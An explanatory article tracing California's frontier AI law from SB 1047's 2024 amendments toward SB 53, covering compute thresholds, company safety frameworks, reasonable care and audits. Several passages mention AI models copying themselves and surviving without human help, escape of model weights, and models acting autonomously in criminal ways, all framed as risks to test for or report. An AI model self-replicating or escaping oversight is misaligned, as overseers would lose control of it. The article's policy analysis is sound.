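# From SB 1047's duty of reasonable care to SB 53's developer-defined thresholds: California's frontier AI law, 2024 to 2026

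## Safety frameworks, three kinds of threshold, and reasonable care

California's frontier AI law governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Its centerpiece is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty events and comparable disasters, and a state agency would have issued guidance on what such care involves. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that sets their own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

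SB 1047 took its duty of reasonable care from negligence law, which is centuries old. Both bills took the idea of a written safety plan from the AI companies, where it was a few months old when Wiener introduced SB 1047.

### Frontier models and 10^26 operations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March text, gives OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples from the spring of 2024. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, legislators instead used the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, which a company can count before it knows what its model can do.

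Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. The figure of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) is the total for the whole training run, not a speed. The March text also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so the actual time would be longer.

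Wiener put the largest models then in existence at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, expected a model above the threshold to cost at least $100 million. The threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it to determine which developers had to report to the federal government.

Wiener defended counting training operations on the grounds that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, while its performance on any one task rises much less predictably. A developer doing a very large training run therefore has good reason to expect a stronger model but very little idea whether that model can, say, help someone make a nerve agent, which is why the bill required testing. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that any compute threshold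 would be obsolete within a year, and that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. Both objections are stronger against using compute to measure danger than against using it to decide which developers must test their models, although a threshold in the wrong place will still miss some developers who should be testing.

### What the companies had promised by early 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. Some then went further and published written plans, now known as safety frameworks, for finding and reducing severe risks from their own models. The central rule of such a plan is that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, which a specified test would reveal, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it carries on.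 That ability is called the capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) is the clearest short example, and by now a historical one. It sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely copied from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it did either of two things:

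- It substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what a person could already manage using search engines and textbooks.
- It showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set list of tasks.

A model also counted if it could do these things only after further tuning, at less than 1% of the original training cost.

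Anthropic committed to testing for these abilities every time effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning point and the dangerous abilities themselves. A model that passed the warning point just after one test would therefore be tested again at four times the compute, still inside the margin. If a test gave a warning, Anthropic had to pause training unless its level 3 security was ready, meaning protection good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. Releasing the model required more, including a period in which experts as skilled as outside specialists tried and failed to get help from it with causing a catastrophe.

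Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and it would stop developing any that still scored critical. A model would be rated high in the weapons category if, for example, it gave someone who had taken an introductory biology course enough help to create a biological threat.

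These were serious documents. OpenAI called its own levels speculative, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about which threats to test for. But each company set its own thresholds, ran most of its own tests and could rewrite its plan. Anthropic's board, for example, could amend the policy after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047 and wanted outside audits in it, complained that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". Both documents have since changed a good deal. OpenAI has replaced its beta, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April of that year.

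### Scope, harm and capability

People in this debate use "threshold" to mean three different things, and many arguments go wrong by switching from one meaning to another.

The scope threshold determines who has to obey the law. The March 2024 text set it at 10^26 operations and also covered models of similar performance. Other versions and laws use training cost or company revenue.

The same text of the bill defined the harms it covered as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity. The companies had set much higher thresholds. Anthropic's policy concerned thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the latter several hundred times the bill's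 dollar threshold.

The capability threshold determines when a developer must act. It describes what a model can do, rather than how large it is or how bad the result would be.

The capability threshold has to be set separately from the definition of harm. The March text roughly equated the two, defining a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. For a $500 million cyberattack, that would mean testing whether the model could enable one, which nobody can do. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that a dollar figure for damage would be extremely hard to assess in early testing. A laboratory can check something closer to OpenAI's "high" level for cybersecurity, that is, whether the model, with tools but without human help, can find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets.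 Somebody has to decide that this ability, rather than a slightly weaker or stronger one, is where the risk of the listed harm becomes serious.

The legislature, an agency writing guidance, a jury after a disaster, or the developer could set the capability threshold. Which of them should do so was the central question in California's law between 2024 and 2026. The scope threshold and the harm definition also changed and drew much of the lobbying, but neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 let developers set either one.

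### Reasonable care

Under negligence law, a person who carelessly injures someone else has to pay for the harm. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and by failing caused them actual harm. In *Ortega v. Kmart Corp.* (2001), the California Supreme Court listed these four elements as duty, breach, causation and damages.

California's *Civil Code section 1714* makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. This duty of ordinary care, which is the same as reasonable care, covers AI developers even without an AI statute. Under the model jury instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces in *401. Basic Standard of Care*, jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, without a number or checklist to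 apply.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) shows how this works. A truck driver for the grocery chain had stopped to eat beside Interstate 10, near an "Emergency Parking Only" sign and about 16 feet from the nearest traffic lane. Adelelmo Cabral's pickup truck swerved off the freeway and hit the trailer, killing him. The jury put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on the truck driver. Ralphs argued that it had owed Cabral no duty at all, but the court disagreed. It explained that judges decide whether a duty exists for a whole category of conduct, such as stopping beside freeways, while jurors decide whether a particular defendant was careful enough in the circumstances, including the time of day and the distance from the road.

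Foreseeability matters to both decisions. The judge considers whether that kind of conduct is likely enough to lead to that kind of injury, and the jury considers whether this defendant should have foreseen this danger.

Custom also helps juries judge reasonable care. The *Cabral* jury heard a highway engineer testify that freeway safety standards disapprove of massive obstacles within 30 feet of the lanes. Such evidence can be persuasive without being decisive. American courts generally treat an industry's habits the same way; New Mexico's jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, describes compliance with custom as "evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". By 2024, the leading AI companies had promised to test for dangerous abilities before release, so a developer that skipped such tests would have had to justify that choice. A developer that ran the same tests as its competitors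 could still have lost if the jury thought those tests were too weak.

A duty of care is less certain for AI developers than section 1714 suggests. Most of the disasters that worried legislators involve a third party, such as a terrorist or hacker, using the model to cause harm. The case notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) include the rule that a defendant has no duty to protect people from third parties unless a special relationship exists. But in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) restated for the California Supreme Court that the general duty applies to a defendant who has created a risk of harm, and releasing a model that can coach an amateur through making a pathogen seems to create such a risk. Both sides could cite case law, so a statute that imposes the duty outright would spare the plaintiff this argument.

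Damage is one of the four elements of negligence, so a suit ordinarily has to wait until someone has been harmed. The law still has an effect before then, because companies that expect to pay for accidents try to avoid them. But compensation is a poor remedy for an engineered epidemic, and the company responsible may not be able to pay it.

Waiting also means that jurors judge a decision after they know how it turned out. Formally, foreseeability depends on what the defendant could have known at the time, and the *Gilead* decision, from August 2026, shows how seriously the court takes the problem. Patients who had taken one of Gilead's HIV drugs claimed that the company had carelessly delayed a second drug that it knew was safer. When Gilead shelved the second drug, it had laboratory and animal research plus a 14-day trial with 30 people. The court held that a manufacturer in that position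 has no duty to the first drug's users. Groban worried that jurors would second-guess complex research decisions based on provisional data, and saw no clear limit to the patients' theory. One justice, Evans, dissented.

*Gilead* is about failing to sell a safer product, and the patients conceded that the drug they took was not defective. *Gilead* would not excuse a developer that releases a model it has good reason to think is dangerous. Still, tests of a frontier model's abilities are provisional, much like a small early drug trial, and a developer's lawyers would presumably argue this. Groban also pointed out that statutes and regulations, as well as court decisions, can define reasonable care in a particular field, which matters for any AI bill.

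### Standards, rules and disclosure duties

Lawyers call reasonable care a standard. It names a goal and leaves someone to judge, case by case, whether the defendant met it. A rule, such as "Emergency parking only", fixes the required conduct in advance, so a driver can tell whether he is breaking it without guessing what a jury would think. When the legislature has set no such rule, jurors must decide both the facts and, in the words of a decision quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, "what the unformulated standard is of reasonable conduct".

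Under a disclosure duty, California would make every trucking company publish its own policy on where its drivers may stop, instead of putting up signs or leaving the matter to juries. An ordinary disclosure duty would require only publication. The stronger form, which SB 53 uses, would also require the company to follow its policy. The state wouldn't decide under either form whether 16 feet is far enough from the traffic, so a company that published "anywhere off the pavement" and followed that policy would fully comply.

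Each approach has a drawback. Rules go out of date, which was the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the 10^26 threshold. Standards keep up with the technology, but a developer can't be sure it has met one until a court rules, and by then it is too late to act differently. Disclosure requires little expertise from the state and gives outsiders information they didn't have before, but it lets the company choose how careful to be.

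The three also interact. Violating a safety statute can raise a presumption of negligence, but the Judicial Council of California notes that complying with one does not prove that a defendant was careful. So a developer that complies with a disclosure law could still face a negligence suit after a disaster, unless the statute provides otherwise. Once every large developer has published its practices, a plaintiff's lawyer can show them to the jury as evidence of the industry's custom.

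### How a California bill becomes law

Bills change a great deal as they move through the California Legislature, so a statement that is true of the March 2024 version of SB 1047 can be false of the August version. A bill begins in either the Senate or the Assembly, where committees and then the full house vote on it, usually after amending it. The other house repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote again to concur, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. Except in an emergency, neither house can pass a bill until its text, including amendments, has been online for 72 hours, according to CSQ's *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works* (2022). Clerks then prepare the enrolled bill, a clean copy of the final text that they check against what the two houses approved.

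The enrolled bill goes to the governor, who can sign it, let it become law unsigned, or veto it and return it with objections. At the end of a session, the governor has about 30 days to act on roughly a thousand bills. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does.

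## February to August 2024: how SB 1047 arrived at reasonable care

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between then and August 22, and "reasonable care" became the bill's central duty only in the last two. Under the February version, a developer first had to decide whether it could rule out a dangerous ability that the bill defined.

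### The positive safety determination

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", which included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a company had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. The ability to enable one of the bill's listed harms counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had tuned the model to bring it out.

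Because the model didn't exist yet, the bill let the company make the determination by comparing it with other models. The new model had to be one that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a positive determination. This option was of little use to a company trying to build the best model.

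A company that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. But it first needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. The bill therefore included "reasonable assurance" from the first day, but as a test for the protocol. It also included "critical harm", but only as a cross-reference to the list of harms in the definition of hazardous capability.

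After training, the company had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still couldn't, it had to add safeguards before release, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

A determination did not protect a company that had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. Under the bill, a risk counted as foreseeable if a developer of a comparable model or the federal AI Safety Institute, among others, had identified it by the time of release. By March 20, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, the bill also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

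### April to June: exemption and assurance

The April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". It also changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a company could skip the determination and write a protocol instead. A company that wanted the exemption still had to show the same things as under the February text.

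That test changed on June 5, after the Senate had passed the bill 32–1. The California Legislature's text of that date required a company seeking the exemption to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This was easier to meet than excluding a possibility, at least on paper, because a developer could now admit that some unlikely route to a hazardous capability remained open and still qualify.

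The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, replied that developers still could not do it. The Chamber argued that developers have to train a model to test it, but could not start training until they had made the determination, which left them in "a perpetual catch-22". *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on June 18, quotes this objection at length and agrees that the exemption made little sense.

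The Chamber was partly right. Developers can't test a model before training it, so at that stage they could rely on little besides the benchmark shortcut. But the Chamber was wrong to claim that the bill prevented developers from training frontier models altogether. A company without an exemption could train under a protocol, as it could have under the February text.

### June: hazardous capability gives way to critical harm

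The Assembly committee abolished the exemption for a reason of its own. The bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so the committee considered it inconsistent to exempt some of them fully. The Chamber had almost certainly hoped for a different solution, since every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess its model's risks.

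The same amendments, which went into the June 20 text, removed the term "hazardous capability". The committee thought the two overlapping terms were confusing and kept only "critical harm", whose definition now listed the harms. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm".

The committee described this as simpler language, but it also changed what a developer had to show. A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent did not qualify for the old exemption, however well the company guarded it. Now every model was assessed on how much risk remained, which good safeguards could reduce.

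The change also ended the state's attempt to define which capabilities were dangerous. The June 5 text had given a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, until July 1, 2026 to issue guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for the exemption's shortcut. Developers claiming the exemption had to incorporate that guidance, so the agency would have been setting something close to a capability threshold. The committee deleted this task along with the exemption. Developers would now have to decide for themselves which capabilities made a critical harm too likely, and the state could disagree with them afterwards. This was 15 months before Newsom signed SB 53, which went much further in leaving the definition to developers.

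Two smaller changes made the bill stricter. The old definition excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without a covered model. The committee worried that this might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because its maker could have used a knife instead. It replaced the exclusion with a narrower one, which covered harms that came from publicly accessible information. The bill had also required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting Merriam-Webster, the committee concluded that this arguably meant they only had to try, and replaced it with a flat prohibition.

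### The Frontier Model Division

The February bill placed the Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would review developers' annual certifications, publish summaries of them, advise the attorney general on violations, and charge fees to cover its costs. It would also draft model jury instructions, under which jurors would consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies.

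The division's real power was over guidance. A developer without a positive determination was legally required to "implement all covered guidance", which included any guidance the division issued, federal guidance and industry best practices. The protocol also had to meet any further criteria the division set.

The April amendments narrowed the category by dropping practices that only academics or nonprofits recommended, along with the standards of private standard-setting bodies. In June, the committee reduced the requirement so that developers only had to "consider" applicable guidance. This ended the agency's power to bind developers through guidance, two months before the agency was removed from the bill.

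The committee gave the division two other powers in return. From 2027 it could change the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law, and it would accredit the auditors whom developers had to hire from 2028. Because the division would now influence both who had to comply and how strictly, the committee put a five-member Board of Frontier Models above it. The governor would appoint one member each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and the two houses of the legislature would choose the other two. The committee also moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

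This was the arrangement in July, when the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) advised clients that they would have to file their protocols with the division.

### Penalties before harm, and perjury

Under the February bill, the state could impose civil penalties on a developer even if there had been no harm or imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Courts could issue injunctions, including orders to delete a model, only in response to such harm or an imminent threat. The bill required the attorney general to sue if the attorney general had reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

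The April text left the decision to sue to the attorney general. In June the legislature based the penalties on the cost of computing power alone, so the developer of a model trained with $100 million of computing power would face a penalty of at most $10 million for a first violation. It also ruled out civil penalties for violations before 2026. From 2026, however, the state could fine a developer for an inadequate protocol even if no harm had occurred.

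Amendments extended the bill's perjury provision before later ones removed it. In February it applied only to the certificate in which a developer explained its positive determination before training. By mid-April it also covered the annual certificate of compliance, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. In June the committee removed the exemption's certificate but kept perjury for the annual one, and for another due within 30 days of a model's release. The Chamber of Commerce cited potential criminal liability as one reason for opposing the bill.

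### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

On July 23, Anthropic sent Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, a "Support If Amended" letter (Anthropic, 2024). The company agreed that AI developers lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and should have protocols for doing so. It mainly objected to letting the state enforce the content of those protocols before any harm occurred. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, and applying it to a single product launch had still uncovered many ambiguities. The company saw a substantial risk that a new agency without firsthand experience of building frontier models would be wrong about what worked.

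Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Each company would write and publish its own protocol, and before a disaster the state would check only that companies had published their protocols, followed them and told the truth about them. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that courts would not hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's plans, but it argued that AI developers have a duty to take reasonable measures against such misuse because they can train a model to refuse to help.

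Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the changes followed Anthropic's suggestions. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers more generally. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Comparing the July letter with Calvin's overview and the final text shows how much Anthropic got:

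| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome in August |
|---|---|
| No enforcement of a protocol's content before harm | Partly met: civil penalties now required harm or an imminent risk, but injunctions remained available |
| Protocol quality as a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
| No Frontier Model Division | Met, but other state bodies kept some of its powers |
| No mention of perjury | Met |
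| No compulsory public price lists for models and computing power | Met |
| A published, redacted protocol instead of filings with the division | Mostly met: the attorney general would also receive a copy and could see the full version |
| No need to specify every test before training | Mostly met: developers would record specific tests before release |
| A fine-tuned model counts as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million, without the 10% alternative |
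| Fewer whistleblower duties, and none for contractors | Partly met: lighter duties for contractors |
| No identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Not met |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Not met |
| No catch-all category of critical harm, and an exclusion for US military and intelligence work | Not met |

The amended bill gave the Government Operations Agency the Frontier Model Division's three main jobs: adjusting the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. It kept the Board of Frontier Models to oversee that work and expanded it from five members to nine. Instead of submitting certificates under penalty of perjury, developers would send the attorney general statements of compliance, which existing law on false filings still covered.

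Anthropic wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred. Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, a high bar. Anthropic also feared that binding rules for auditors could bring back some of the prescriptive control that was removed along with the division. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who opposed the bill, acknowledged on August 19 that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still objected to its underlying design.

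### Care instead of assurance

The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The enrolled text that the Legislature sent to Newsom required a protocol to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, which concedes part of the objection to reasonable assurance. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a test that finds no such ability may only mean that the testers were not good enough. The bill's supporters could reply that it had never required certainty, and that since June it had required assurance only against unreasonable risks. The Assembly committee had also said that the risk assessments broadly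 matched what developers already claimed to do. These replies address the charge that the standard was impossible to meet, but they leave open how much evidence would have been enough, because the bill defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not.

A developer might hire skilled outside testers and run every test its competitors run, but still get ambiguous results on whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen. Under the July text, that developer might have been unable to honestly write the required protocol, which had to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance". Under the August text, the question was whether a careful developer would have tested and protected the model in the same way. That is still vague, but courts have long experience answering such questions, and the answer depends more on what the developer did than on what it could prove about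 the model.

The bill still prohibited even careful developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Anthropic's July proposal had given reasonable care a narrower role. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the quality of its protocol would be evidence. Wiener accepted this but also wrote reasonable care into the duties that applied before training and release. The state could no longer fine a developer for breaching those duties, however, unless harm or an imminent risk followed.

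When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the 2024 effort. That phrase describes the February bill much better than the August one. In its earlier letter to Newsom, the company had warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted harder incentives as well, and named stronger liability for catastrophes as one option.

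## August 2024: what SB 1047 would have required

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate accepted the amended text the next day. The enrolled bill sent to Governor Newsom listed nearly all of a developer's safety duties in Section 22603, roughly in the order a company would encounter them. Section 22606 covered what the attorney general could do about a violation and how a court should judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

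### Covered models and critical harm

The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own data centers would count what it would have paid to rent the same computing power. Fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on the duties of a developer for the new model.

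The original developer also had duties toward "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of its model and some modified versions. This definition was poorly drafted. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that strips a model of its safeguards. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The gap probably mattered little, because developers had to test for the effects of later fine-tuning anyway, and releasing the original model could itself count as enabling a disaster.

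The critical harms fell under the same four headings as in March: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a model's own criminal conduct, and other harms of comparable severity. Cyberattacks and a model's own conduct had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A cyberattack counted only if a model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. A model's own conduct counted only if the model acted with limited human oversight and did something that, if done by a human, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. In every case, a covered model or a derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it.

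The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". Its $500 million threshold for damage is easier to reach than it sounds. *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line reading of the near-final text, points out that the CrowdStrike computer outage in the summer of 2024 seems to have cost more than that.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without such a model. "Ordinary person" was a late addition. Calvin explained that harm would still count if a model pieced together obscure virology papers the way an expert would and so helped someone release a bioweapon. The definition also excluded harm from a larger piece of software if the model inside it had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the damage. It also excluded harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially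 enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's backers, predicted that judges would consider whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the model.

### Before training

Before it began training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services). It would also have needed a way to shut down the training run, the finished model and every copy under its control. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) reports Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li's warning that other companies would be reluctant to build on models that their developer could shut down. The final text made clear that developers would not have to shut down copies on other people's computers, which the June text had left in some doubt.

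The third requirement was a safety and security protocol. Mowshowitz joked that Meta could meet the bare definition of a protocol with a document that dismissed safety, as long as Meta followed it. Section 22603 ruled this out by requiring nine elements. The most important was the first, under which the protocol's protections had to be good enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable care. A company could therefore have broken the law by writing a bad plan, even if it carried the plan out perfectly.

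The other elements mostly required the plan to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The plan had to identify a testing procedure and describe how the tests accounted for changes after training, such as fine-tuning or adding tools. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one, and state when the company would shut the model down and how the company could amend the plan.

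The developer would then have had to implement the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish it before training began. It could have redacted passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could have requested the full version. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risk, so it could still have had more to do after completing every listed step.

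### Before use or release

A second set of duties would have applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Internal use would have counted too, so a company would have had to meet these duties before using the model to write its own software, even if no customer ever saw the model.

The bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, traceable to the model.

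Traceability matters because victims may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company's. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help.

Section 22603(c) would also have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Unlike the duties about testing and safeguards, the ban depended on the model's risk rather than the developer's effort. A company that had tested its model as well as anyone could might still have been barred from releasing it if, a week before launch, an outside researcher published a trick that defeated all its safeguards. A careless company with a harmless model would not have been subject to the ban, but it would still have breached its testing duties.

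The bill didn't define "unreasonable risk". The backers' summary calls it a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which adds little. Presumably a court would have weighed the likelihood and size of the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of making it safer, as courts do in negligence cases. A small chance of an epidemic might then be unreasonable even if the same chance of a power failure causing $500 million in damage was not.

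### Audits, statements and incident reports

From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess compliance with all of section 22603, describe any violations, and examine the company's internal controls. Because that section included the duty of reasonable care, the auditor would have needed to judge whether the company's protocol was good enough, as well as whether the company had done what it promised. Judging the protocol is much harder, and few firms in 2024 could have done it. The developer would have had to publish the report, with the same limits on redaction as for the protocol.

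Within 30 days of first using or releasing a model, and every year after that, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The statement had to assess the nature and size of the critical harms the model might cause, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. Putting this in writing would have been uncomfortable, since the statement would be among the first documents a plaintiff's lawyer requested after a disaster.

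Developers would also have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. An incident would have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. It could have been a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, or unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm.

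The bill would also have let employees report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even if their employer wasn't breaking any law, and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

### What the state would have defined

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency would have had to update the compute thresholds, issue binding rules for auditors, and publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all three before they took effect.

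The agency's power over the thresholds was limited. It could change the number of operations, but the $100 million and $10 million figures could rise only with inflation unless the legislature passed another law. Mowshowitz expected computing to become so cheap by 2027 that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million. Any model above the cost threshold would then already be above the compute threshold, so lowering the compute threshold would cover no new developers. The agency could only raise it, which would exempt some developers.

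The rules for auditors would have been binding, but they were not due until a year after audits were to begin. In 2026, auditors would have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

The guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the duties in section 22603. The word "requirements" is misleading, because a developer only had to "consider" the guidance, along with industry best practices and advice from federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The backers' summary calls it voluntary. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that such guidelines would become de facto rules.

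Ball had a point, because a developer that ignored the guidance entirely would have broken the law. One that considered the guidance and rejected it would have had to explain why to an auditor and perhaps later to a court, and many companies would have found it easier to comply. Still, a developer with a good reason to do something else could have done it, an important change from the February bill, which made guidance compulsory. The timing was also awkward, because the state could have fined developers for violations from January 2026 but had until January 2027 to publish any guidance.

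The Board would have had nine members from 2026. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of its choice. Nobody with a financial interest in a company the Board regulated could have served, which would have made it hard to fill the industry seat from any leading AI company. Members were supposed to take instructions from no one, but whoever appointed them could have removed them at will.

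SB 1047 would not have set a capability threshold. The agency could have suggested one in its guidance, for instance that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can help a biology student make a known pathogen, but developers would not have had to adopt it. The bill did not require protocols to contain numerical thresholds, and The Nation (2024) observed that it did not specify what the protocols had to be. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kohler quotes in support of the bill, saw this as a strength because it left design decisions and testing methods to the companies.

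So the developer chose its own threshold first, and a court could later decide that the choice had been careless.

### How a court would have judged care

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

1. The quality of the developer's protocol.
2. How faithfully the developer implemented and followed it.
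3. How the protocol, both as written and as carried out, measured up against those of companies with similarly powerful models.
4. How thoroughly the developer had looked for, recorded, assessed and dealt with the risk that its model would lead to a critical harm.

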